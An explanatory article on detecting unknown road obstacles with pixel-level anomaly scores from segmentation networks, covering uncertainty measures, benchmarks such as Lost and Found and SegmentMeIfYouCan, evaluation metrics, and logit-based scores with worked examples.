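# Detecting unexpected road obstacles with pixel-level anomaly scores

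## Why a segmentation network misses an object it was never taught

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Cars with automated driving functions use it to map where the road, pavement and cyclists are in a camera image. Most research on street scenes uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs with a label for each pixel. Tyres, crates, mattresses and deer also turn up on roads, but the network has no label for them. Pixel-level anomaly detection tries to fix this by adding a second output, a score for each pixel that should be high wherever the image shows something outside the fixed list of classes.

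Better segmentation networks have not removed this old problem. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) still starts from street scenes in which a modern network mislabels or overlooks the obstacle.

### From logits to labels

A segmentation network is a function. In goes an image of H by W pixels with three colour values each. Out come K numbers for every pixel, one per known class. These raw numbers are the logits. A Cityscapes image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, so 19 classes make some 40 million logits. The softmax function then turns the logits f at each pixel into probabilities:

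$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability wins and becomes the pixel's label.

Suppose the logits at one pixel are 9 for road, 4 for pavement, 2 for car and 0 for each of the other sixteen classes. Softmax gives road a probability of 99%. If we subtract 7 from every logit, road has only 2 and every other class is negative, but softmax still gives road 99% because it depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must add up to one over the 19 classes, and no class means "none of these". The 99% therefore only compares road with the other eighteen classes, so it is much weaker evidence for road than it seems. A pixel on a lost tyre goes through the same calculation, so it also gets one of the known labels.

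Training gives no reason to expect that the winning probability, which the literature calls the network's confidence, will be low on a tyre. It rewards high probability for the right class on known things and does not constrain the output on anything else. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, the most common family. These networks use the activation function max(0, x), which divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For almost any input x, the scaled input αx stays inside a single region once α is large enough. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. The proof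 requires only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region, which is practically always true of a normally trained network.

As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem does not apply directly to the tyre. It relies on scaling the input without limit, but a photograph's pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The theorem does show that we cannot assume confidence falls as inputs get stranger. Experiments are needed to find out whether it falls for a given object on a given road.

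### What becomes of the object

Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, distinguish three outcomes when a segmentation network meets an unknown object. The network may give the whole object one wrong label, as when it labelled a bird as a person. It may give different parts of the object different labels, as when it labelled a dog partly person, partly vegetation and partly terrain. Or it may give the object the same label as its background, as when it labelled boxes on a street as street.

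*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) reports a separate test of two strong segmentation networks, SETR and Mask2Former, on a mixed set of indoor and outdoor photographs. The networks labelled several unknown objects as a common neighbouring class, such as wall or building, that the objects looked nothing like, and labelled the others as something they resembled. Mask2Former made these errors although it labels whole regions and has a spare "void" output for regions that match no class, so the errors are not limited to networks that work pixel by pixel.

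Flagging the pixels where the network is unsure can still miss an object it was never taught. A standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 4.2 bits when all 19 classes have equal shares. According to Di Biase and colleagues, only the patchwork dog stands out by this measure. Entropy is low on the bird and the boxes because the network gives one class nearly all the probability on both.

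Merging into the road is the most dangerous outcome because the car's planner looks for a path through the area labelled drivable. A bird labelled as a person still makes the car brake, perhaps harder than it needs to, and a dog labelled as a patchwork of classes still leaves a hole in the drivable area. Boxes labelled as road leave nothing to steer around. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) therefore search for obstacles only inside the predicted road, since the car will not plan a path anywhere else. But confusing an obstacle with something that isn't drivable can also be dangerous. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, recall the first fatal crash with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, where the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky.

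An obstacle may leave a hole in the road that the network predicts. Lis and colleagues tested the simplest possible detector based on this, which flags any group of non-road pixels that the predicted road fully encloses. To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it had to flag between 85% and 92% of the normal road pixels, depending on the images, which makes it useless on its own. Yan and Elger improve on this by drawing a polygon around the road that Mask2Former predicts and treating gaps inside it as candidates. They discard a candidate if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises an ordinary thing such as a car. Merged with a second anomaly score, this gave the highest accuracy of the methods they compared on images from Lost and Found, a dataset of lost cargo on German streets. But looking for gaps cannot find an object that the network has labelled entirely as road, because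 such an object leaves no gap.

### Unknown object, anomaly, road obstacle

An unknown object is one that belongs to none of the known classes, so whether an object is unknown depends on which classes are on the list. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark on which much of the field compares its methods, likewise defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour absent from the training data is not an anomaly, because it still fits the definition of a car. A road obstacle is anything on the drivable surface that a car should not hit, whether its class is known or unknown, so an unknown object off the drivable surface is not a road obstacle.

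Other papers define these terms differently, which matters when comparing results. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, reserve "anomaly" for a rare specimen of a known class, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and call objects from unknown categories out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024), a road obstacle must fall outside the predefined classes, which excludes a stationary car. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, define an anomaly as an observation z where the probability density p(z) of the data is extremely low. They note that re-encoding the same data can move an outlier into a high-density region, so an observation is rare only relative to a given representation.

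Some hard cases, judged by the benchmark's sense of the words:

| Case | Unknown object? | Road obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Car parked in the lane | No, "car" is on the list | Yes |
| Sofa on a balcony | Yes | No, it is off the road |
| Person lying on the road | No, "person" is on the list | Yes |
| Pothole | Hardly an object at all | Only if deep enough to do harm |
| Manhole cover | No, part of the road | No |
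| Shadow | No | No |

An anomaly score cannot be a vehicle's only obstacle detector. Even a perfect score would be low on the parked car, so the network has to detect it through the ordinary "car" label. The sofa should get a high score but should not trigger an alarm, because it is off the road. For this reason, many tests count only the pixels on the road.

The person lying down belongs to a labelled class, so a strict test of anomaly detection counts a high score there as an error. But street photographs mostly show people upright, and a network may well fail on the posture. This person would be an anomaly in the terminology of Shoeb and colleagues. Human annotators also have trouble with such cases. Those who labelled Lost and Found marked children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both.

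The benchmark by Chan and colleagues is unclear about potholes. Its task is to find any non-drivable region on the road, which would include a deep hole, but its labelling policy marks objects that the road encloses as obstacles and treats road that merely looks different as normal. Manhole covers and shadows count as normal under this policy, so a detector that reacts to any difference in appearance will raise false alarms on them.

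### One number per pixel

Formally, an anomaly detector of this kind is a function from an image to a score map,

$$s: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^{H \times W},$$

where 𝒳 is the set of colour images of H by W pixels and s(x) holds one real number for each pixel of the image x. The number carries no class. Choosing a threshold δ and flagging every pixel with a score above δ turns the map into a yes-or-no answer. The simplest choice for s is one minus the highest softmax probability, and softmax entropy is another.

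Both of these mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image and remains however much data one collects. Even human annotators put the border between pavement and road in slightly different places, so it is reasonable for the network to split its probabilities there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough data of a kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with a stretch of pavement unlike any in the training images. Training on more photographs of such pavement would remove that uncertainty. An anomaly score is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but kerbs and the edges of distant cars also get high scores.

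To separate the two, imagine many networks that all fit the training data equally well. Shoeb and colleagues describe the standard way of splitting the total uncertainty into an epistemic part and an ambiguous part. For M such networks, where p₁ to p_M are their softmax probabilities at one pixel and p̄ is the average of these, the epistemic part comes to

$$U_{\text{epistemic}} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

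H is the entropy from above. The first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual networks, measures ambiguity. Their difference, the epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose half the networks give a pixel a 99% probability of being road and the other half give it a 99% probability of being car. The averaged prediction is 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic. If every network instead gives 50% to road and 50% to pavement, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is epistemic. A single softmax output cannot distinguish these two cases.

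Kendall and Gal measured both quantities on a network trained on CamVid, a set of road scenes, and then ran it on photographs of indoor rooms. Epistemic uncertainty rose nearly ninefold. They describe ambiguity as staying roughly constant, but in their segmentation results it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The two are harder to separate in practice than in the formula, and Shoeb and colleagues also warn that they are strongly correlated in many practical settings.

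### Why one network rather than many

Researchers cannot average over all plausible networks, so they sample a few. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through one network several times, switching off a different random part each time. A deep ensemble runs the image through several networks, each trained from scratch. Both methods take extra time, and an ensemble also needs memory for every extra set of weights, on a computer that has other driving tasks to run.

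Kendall and Gal needed 150 milliseconds for one pass over a 640 by 480 image on a 2017-era graphics card, and taking 50 dropout samples often made the process 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time. Hardware has improved since, but in *U-SEG* (2026), inference time on Cityscapes still grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. In *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) describe one workaround that uses successive video frames in place of repeated passes.

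Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need more computation than a single network, but in the benchmark figures they mostly did not detect obstacles better. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still describes deep ensembles as a gold standard for uncertainty. But on the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, an ensemble reached an average precision (AP, where 100 is perfect) of 1.1 and Monte Carlo dropout 3.7, while the plain softmax score of a single network reached 15.7. Methods in the benchmark can use different underlying networks, which may explain part of the gap.

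On the Lost and Found validation images, whose streets resemble the Cityscapes training images, a dropout-based measure of epistemic uncertainty reached an AP of 48.4, against 29.4 for softmax entropy. On photographs that Lis and colleagues took of less familiar road surfaces, it reached only 13.0, against 26.2 for softmax entropy. Lis and colleagues explain that the network has not learned unfamiliar asphalt, so high epistemic uncertainty there is correct even though the asphalt is not an obstacle. Any score meant to detect the unknown has this problem, including those that need only one pass, such as the method in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021).

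Another approach reconstructs the image instead of measuring uncertainty. Image resynthesis generates a new photograph from the label map alone, and another network compares it with the original. Boxes labelled as road are redrawn as bare road, so the mismatch reveals them. The method fails when the label map is a patchwork, because the generator cannot make a sensible picture from noise. JSRNet reconstructs only the road, and DaCUP extends it with a richer model of road appearance. Lis and colleagues instead erase the road patch by patch, fill in each hole from its surroundings, and look for what has disappeared. On the obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 37.7 for resynthesis, 28.1 for JSRNet and 81.5 for DaCUP, so the better versions score far higher than plain softmax. They name slow inference as the main drawback, since each frame must be labelled,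 rebuilt and compared in turn. Newer designs such as *LARAD* (2026) put the anomaly reasoning inside a single segmentation network to avoid the delay of a cascade.

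## How a pixel-level anomaly score is tested

Chan and colleagues ran the plain softmax score of one network on four sets of street photographs. It reached an AP of 28.0 on the anomaly images of their own benchmark, 15.7 on its obstacle images, 30.1 on test images from Lost and Found, and 5.6 on images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, which also come from Lost and Found. The sets differed in their objects, their roads and the part of each image that was scored, so an AP means little unless the test set is known.

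### The photographs

For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues drove a car with a stereo camera towards pallets, tyres, balls and ride-on toy cars in 13 street scenes. They filmed 112 sequences and labelled every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) places the recordings in greater Stuttgart, typically in housing areas, car parks and industrial areas. It reports 42 types of object, whereas Pinggera and colleagues report 37.

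These objects are small in the image. The camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an object 5 cm high is about six pixels tall at 20 metres, and a crate 40 cm wide and 30 cm high covers about 250 pixels at 50 metres. The labels trace the obstacles finely and the free road coarsely. They do not divide the rest of the scene into classes, so a test that uses these labels can only count pixels on the road.

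Chan and colleagues removed the images in which children or bicycles count as hazards, and a few with faulty labels. The remaining set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 obstacles, all in clear weather. Many of the images are nearly identical because they come from video, and one sequence contributes 18 frames, so a detector's failure on one tyre can appear in the results many times. Chan and colleagues count only nine types of object, seven of them in NoKnown. This low count may come from the nine test objects that never appear in the training part of Lost and Found.

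Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) designed *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* to score the whole image, not just the road, because an object is harder to tell from a building than from asphalt, which differs strongly from it in texture. They took frames from Lost and Found, dropped those with children and bicycles, and labelled every pixel as unknown object, background from the Cityscapes classes, or void, which is not scored. This gave 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images from other locations.

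Their benchmark also has a synthetic part, Fishyscapes Static, with 30 public and 1,000 hidden images. Blum and colleagues pasted animals, boats, sofas and other objects from a general photo collection into Cityscapes scenes and adjusted them to match the surroundings. They added artificial fog to some images to prevent cheating by comparison with the original photographs. Pasting provides many objects with little effort, but a detector may learn to notice the pasting instead of the object. The benchmark's real photographs help check for this. Shoeb and colleagues leave Static out of their survey because many detectors train on pasted objects, so the test resembles the training. A third part, Fishyscapes Web, repeats the pasting every three months with objects newly collected from the internet.

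Blum and colleagues keep the larger test sets hidden because, if both the normal images and the unknown objects were public, someone could train a classifier to tell those two apart. Its high score would be indistinguishable from that of a method that can detect unknown objects in general. The same risk applies to any such benchmark.

SegmentMeIfYouCan also keeps its test labels private and has two tracks. The anomaly track consists of 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unstaged object. In 59 of the images the only anomalies are animals, and in 23 they are unusual vehicles such as rickshaws, jet skis and carriages. The objects can be anywhere in the image and range in size from 122 pixels to 883,319, which is more than a third of a frame.

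For the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues placed 31 types of objects, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them from different distances. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the image resolution as 1920 by 1080. The 388 obstacles range in size from 18 to 77,435 pixels. The surfaces include gravel, brick, cracked asphalt, a motorway and a wet road that reflects the sun. Only pixels within the road area are scored.

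The obstacle track's 327 main test images contain no night scenes, so a score on them is no evidence about driving in the dark. Papers disagree on this. Chan and colleagues describe the track as covering night and snow, and Shoeb and colleagues write that the 327 images include night scenes. But the appendix by Chan and colleagues breaks the results down into nine scenes, with night and snowstorm listed separately, and the other seven add up to exactly 327 images. Another 85 images, taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, form an extra set that the researchers left out of their main results because it differs so much from the training images. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a later relabelling of the same photographs, counts 412 test images, which is 327 plus 85. Going by the scene names, the only snow in the 327 lies beside a cracked road.

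| Test set | Test images | Where pixels count | Unknown pixels among those counted | Source of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | Road | 0.8% | Staged on German streets |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Whole image except void | 0.3% (validation images) | Staged on German streets |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Whole image except void | 2.4% | Pasted into Cityscapes scenes |
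| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | Whole image except void | 14.4% | Web photographs from many countries |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | Road | 0.3% | Staged on Swiss and German roads |

### Counting pixels

The region of interest is the part of the image whose pixels are evaluated. When this region is the road, high scores on balconies and trees do not affect a detector's results.

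Let U be the set of unknown pixels in the region of interest, N the set of normal pixels there, and D(δ) the set of counted pixels that score above a threshold δ. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unknown. Recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags:

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{|D(\delta) \cap U|}{|D(\delta)|}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{|D(\delta) \cap U|}{|U|}$$

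Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve that this sweep traces:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

A random score has roughly the same precision at every threshold, equal to the share of unknown pixels among those counted. Its AP is therefore about 14.4 on the anomaly track but only 0.3 on the obstacle track. Plain softmax has an AP of 28.0 on the anomaly track, only about twice that of a random score, and 15.7 on the obstacle track, about fifty times that of a random score.

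FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags once its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones:

$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \frac{|D(\delta_{95}) \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{where } \text{recall}(\delta_{95}) = 0.95$$

An FPR95 of 1% sounds excellent. Take a frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels with the proportions of the obstacle track, where 0.12% of all pixels are obstacle and 39.1% are normal road. That makes 2,517 obstacle pixels and about 820,000 road pixels. Catching 95% of the obstacle means 2,391 correct pixels, and 1% of the road means 8,200 false ones:

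$$\text{precision} = \frac{2{,}391}{2{,}391 + 8{,}200} \approx 23\%$$

More than three quarters of the flagged pixels are ordinary road. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 820 road pixels are falsely flagged, and precision rises to 74%. On such images, a difference of less than one percentage point in FPR95 can determine whether most flagged pixels belong to real obstacles.

The field stopped using the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, because of the same arithmetic. Pinggera and colleagues still used it in 2016. A curve that passes through 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate has at least 94% of the maximum possible area under it, so the detector looks nearly perfect. Blum and colleagues chose AP as their main measure because unknown pixels are rare, and added FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

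We can't tell from either number where the false pixels are. The 8,200 pixels could be one patch of about 90 by 90 pixels on a manhole cover, or about 160 separate specks of 50 pixels each.

### Counting objects

Pixel measures also favour large objects, as Pinggera and colleagues pointed out. The largest obstacle in the obstacle track has 4,300 times as many pixels as the smallest. Based on the published pixel shares, it makes up nearly a tenth of all obstacle pixels in the 327 images.

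Suppose a frame shows a crate near the car, covering 9,600 pixels, and a brick farther away, covering 400. A detector outlines the crate exactly, misses the brick completely and wrongly flags a 300-pixel manhole cover. Its pixel recall is 96% and its precision is 97%. This exceeds the 95% recall at which FPR95 is measured, although the detector found only one of the two obstacles.

Component measures give each object the same weight. A component is a connected group of pixels, where a pixel's neighbours are the eight around it. For a true component k, let P be all predicted components that touch it, and let O be the pixels of all other true components. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted intersection over union:

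$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap P|}{|(k \cup P) \setminus O|}$$

Ordinary intersection over union divides the overlap between the prediction and the object by the total area they cover. Merging two neighbouring objects into one blob therefore lowers a detector's score. If two boxes of 500 pixels stand 10 pixels apart and one prediction covers both boxes and the gap, each box scores 500/1,010, or 0.50. The adjusted version leaves the other box out of the denominator, so each scores 500/510, or 0.98. Chan and colleagues argue that knowing which regions are blocked matters more to a car than knowing how many objects block them.

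The corresponding measure for a predicted component k̂ is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of it that lies on true unknown objects, written K(k̂):

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

An object counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A prediction counts as a false positive (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

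$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau) + \text{FN}(\tau) + \text{FP}(\tau)}$$

In the example, the crate is found, the brick is missed and the manhole cover is a false positive, so F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%. The same formula applied to pixels gives 96%. Because the choice of τ is arbitrary, the benchmark reports the mean F1 over eleven thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. An object with an sIoU of 0.62 counts as found at eight of these thresholds.

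The two kinds of measure can rank detectors differently. On the obstacle track, Shoeb and colleagues list one detector with an AP of 94.4 and a mean F1 of 43.3, and another with an AP of 92.0 and a mean F1 of 78.4. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, however, reports that AP and F1 rise and fall together on ISSU, a newer set of Indian road scenes (R² of 0.84 and 0.86 on its two parts), possibly because the objects in ISSU vary so much in size.

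### Objections to the benchmarks

Shoeb and colleagues find the street scenes too simple, mainly because safety rules limit what researchers can record. Hardly any test shows an unknown object that moves, is partly hidden or sits among traffic. A mattress falling in front of moving cars, for example, would be hard to stage. Staging did let Chan and colleagues choose varied surfaces and distances and avoid long runs of near-identical frames. The anomaly track avoids staging, but its photographs do not come from a car's camera, and Shoeb and colleagues leave out an earlier version of it because the camera's height and angle are unrealistic for driving. So neither track shows unstaged objects from a driver's view. Chan and colleagues warn that a good result cannot certify a system for the road.

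The region of interest also simplifies the test. The benchmark supplies the road outline, while a car has to get it from a network that can be wrong. Shoeb and colleagues add that once the road is given, the task is reduced to separating foreground from background. Restricting the test to the road suits its purpose, but the results leave out false alarms on pavements and house fronts.

Before counting components, the benchmark's software deletes every predicted component smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track or 500 pixels on the anomaly track. Shoeb and colleagues object that this discards correct detections of small debris and also hides scattered false ones. The smallest obstacle has 18 pixels and the smallest anomaly 122, so the software would delete even a perfect outline of either, although Chan and colleagues say they based the limits on the smallest true components.

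Chan and colleagues also publish results without this step. At least for the eleven detectors they tested, all from 2021 or before, the filter mostly hid small false positives and hardly ever deleted a correct detection. On the obstacle track at τ = 0.5, no detector found more than four additional obstacles out of 388 when the small components were kept. The false positives multiplied, however, rising from 1,503 to 9,624 for plain softmax and from 158 to 758 for the detector with the highest mean F1, which cut its mean F1 from 54.2 to 30.3. A car would need a similar filter, but its designers would have to set the size without knowing how large the real obstacles are.

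The threshold raises the same problem. To turn scores into components, the software picks the threshold with the best pixel F1 on the test images, which requires their labels. Shoeb and colleagues point out that nobody has such labels on the road, and that the procedure hides the fact that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds. In defence of the rule, Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six detectors and found that the rule usually gave a mean F1 close to the best possible, with a largest gap of 4.1 points. They also let participants submit their own yes-or-no masks. Their check shows that the rule compares detectors fairly, but it also confirms the objection, because the near-best mean F1 comes from a threshold tuned on the test labels. FPR95 has the same weakness, since finding the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels also takes labels. AP needs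 no single threshold, so it does not measure how well any particular alarm would work in a car.

### Scoring separate objects

sIoU is designed not to penalize merged objects, so a flock of sheep can count as one large component. Nekrasov and colleagues argue that a car needs to separate the animals to track them and predict their movements. They gave every object its own label in the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks and in the Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes, 787 test images in all.

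On the anomaly track, the 262 components became 739 objects. On the obstacle track, the count rose from 388 to 557, but these counts are not directly comparable because the first covers 327 images and the second covers 412. If the 85 extra images contain as many obstacles per image as the other 327, they account for about 100 of the 169 additional objects.

A detector in this test submits a mask and a confidence for each object. A mask is correct if its ordinary intersection over union with a true object reaches a set threshold. Varying the confidence cutoff gives a precision-recall curve over objects instead of pixels, and the area under it is the instance AP. AP50 uses a threshold of 50%, and the main score averages the AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Objects as small as 10 pixels count, which partly addresses the complaint about small debris.

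The scores are much lower than in the pixel tests. The best of the three methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tried reached an instance AP of 25.2 and an AP50 of 42.8. Its instance AP was 8.5 for objects under 1,000 pixels and 34.4 for those between 1,000 and 10,000. But a detector can find an object and still get a low instance AP. If a mask falls one pixel short on every side of an object of 10 by 10 pixels, it covers 64 of 100 pixels and fails at seven of the ten limits. That mask would be good enough for braking. The stricter test matters more when the car has to predict where each of several animals will go.

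## Uncertainty scores computed from the network's class outputs

The anomaly scores that take the least computation need only the segmentation network that the car already runs. They reduce the class outputs at each pixel, either logits or softmax probabilities, to one number. This adds little computing time, and most of the scores need no further training.

The table uses an invented network with three classes (road, pavement and fence) to show which pixels each score can tell apart. It lists four pixels and the scores defined below. Every score is signed so that a higher number means a more suspicious pixel.

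| Pixel | Logits (road, pavement, fence) | 1 − maximum softmax | Entropy in bits | −Maximum logit | Energy | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (12, 4, 2) | 0.0004 | 0.005 | −12 | −12.0 | 0 |
| Tyre labelled road | (5, −3, −5) | 0.0004 | 0.005 | −5 | −5.0 | 3.5 |
| Fence | (−5, −3, 5) | 0.0004 | 0.005 | −5 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Kerb | (9, 9, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −9 | −9.7 | 1.5 |

### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

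The oldest score is one minus the highest softmax probability:

$$s = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

Uncertainty scores assume that a network is less confident about things it has never seen. The assumption fails on the tyre pixel. Its logits are all seven points lower than the road pixel's, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives road a probability of 99.96% on both pixels, and no threshold on that probability can separate them.

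Shoeb and colleagues report that the maximum softmax probability reaches an AP of 30.14 and an FPR95 of 33.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, so a threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels also flags about a third of the normal road pixels. On the same images, Monte Carlo dropout reaches an AP of 36.78, compared with only 2.89 for a deep ensemble.

Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared several scores on one network, using the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The maximum softmax probability reached an AP of 6.02 and entropy reached 13.91. Entropy still depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it also gives the road and the tyre the same value.

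The kerb pixel has an entropy of 1 bit, about 200 times that of the tyre, because the network reasonably splits its probability between road and pavement. The same happens with known objects that are hard to classify, such as a distant van that could be a car or a truck. Shoeb and colleagues conclude that entropy reliably indicates an unknown object only where no known objects are ambiguous, which is never the case on a street.

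These pixels add up to many false alarms. An uncertain strip four pixels wide along 1,000 pixels of kerb contains 4,000 pixels, more than the 2,517 obstacle pixels in the average frame worked out earlier. Jung and colleagues measured the effect by choosing the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found and applying it to ordinary Cityscapes images. They counted every flagged pixel as an error and computed the mean intersection over union across the 19 classes, the usual measure of segmentation quality. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, it fell from 80.33% to 19.22%, which makes the label map nearly useless at that threshold.

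Confidence scores also produce false alarms away from borders. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still lists sky and vegetation among the regions they wrongly flag, because clouds or unusual colours make these areas look different from the training images.

### Maximum logit and energy

The maximum logit skips softmax and keeps the overall level of the outputs:

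$$s = -\max_c f_c$$

The road pixel now scores −12 and the tyre −5, so a threshold of −8 separates them. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries in the pixel's feature vector, plus a constant. A class's logit is therefore high only when the features match that class's weights, and a tyre's features may not match any class well.

Training does not guarantee that the overall level of the logits carries information about unknown objects. The usual loss depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could add any constant to all the logits at a pixel without changing its loss. Whether the level is informative has to be tested by experiment. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, the maximum logit reached an AP of 18.77, compared with 13.91 for entropy.

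Energy is a close relative with a probabilistic justification. Suppose the logits define a joint density of an input x and a class c, where Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability one:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax probabilities, so this reading is consistent with the classifier. Summing over the classes gives the density of the input itself:

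$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)} - \log Z$$

Z is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking and the score can leave it out:

$$s = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c}$$

A rare input should then have a high score, but ordinary training fits only the softmax probabilities and does not make the sum follow the true density of street scenes. Some methods therefore retrain the network so that the energy separates known from unknown pixels.

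Without such retraining, energy hardly differs from the maximum logit. The log of the sum exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is 2.9 for 19 classes. On the tyre, the two scores agree to three decimal places. At the kerb, where two logits tie, energy is −9.7 instead of −9, so the border looks slightly more normal.

Newer image models have changed the gap between logit and entropy scores. Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmentation network on top of DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the maximum logit reached an AP of 60.19 and entropy 36.87. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, both reached 42.73, but the maximum logit still had a higher component-level mean F1, at 21.89 against 15.04.

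A stronger network does not necessarily improve every score. Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, measured an AP of 52.0 for entropy on the NoKnown images with an older convolutional network, compared with 36.87 for entropy with DINOv2. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the choice of score, and a ranking of scores is reliable only when they all use the same network.

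### Standardizing the logit for each class

The fence pixel in the table is normal, and its maximum logit is 5, which is typical for a fence in this invented network. The tyre's maximum logit is also 5, so any threshold on the maximum logit that flags the tyre also flags the fence.

Jung and colleagues found this problem in a real network. Each predicted class had its own range of maximum logits, and unknown objects labelled as road could have higher values than genuine pixels of a class such as train. Their remedy compares each pixel with others of the same predicted class. They run the network over the training images and record, for each class c, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the maximum logit over all pixels that the network labels c. At test time, a pixel with predicted class ĉ gets the score

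$$s = -\frac{\max_c f_c - \mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}$$

Suppose the highest class output averages 12 for pixels labelled road or pavement, with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 for pixels labelled fence, with a standard deviation of 1. A tyre pixel labelled road, with an output of 5, has an anomaly score of (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5. A fence pixel with the same output scores 0, as does a road pixel with an output of 12. On the Fishyscapes validation images, standardizing the outputs this way raised AP from 18.77 to 27.61 and cut FPR95 from 38.13% to 15.46%.

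The kerb still scores 1.5, so Jung and colleagues added two steps that use neighbouring pixels:

1. Boundary suppression replaces the scores near a border between predicted classes with averages of nearby scores from outside the border strip. It runs four times, and the strip starts 8 pixels wide and shrinks by 2 each time.
2. Dilated smoothing then averages each pixel with others around it. The filter has 7 by 7 weights that follow a bell curve, and it samples every sixth pixel, so it spans 37 by 37 pixels.

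The two steps together raised AP to 36.55% and lowered FPR95 slightly, to 14.53%. Their order matters because smoothing alone spreads the high border scores into neighbouring regions, which raised FPR95 a little. Both steps also depend on the standardized scale. When Jung and colleagues applied them to the raw maximum logit, AP fell by 1.45 points, since the logit's range differs between classes and averaging across them combines scores that are not comparable.

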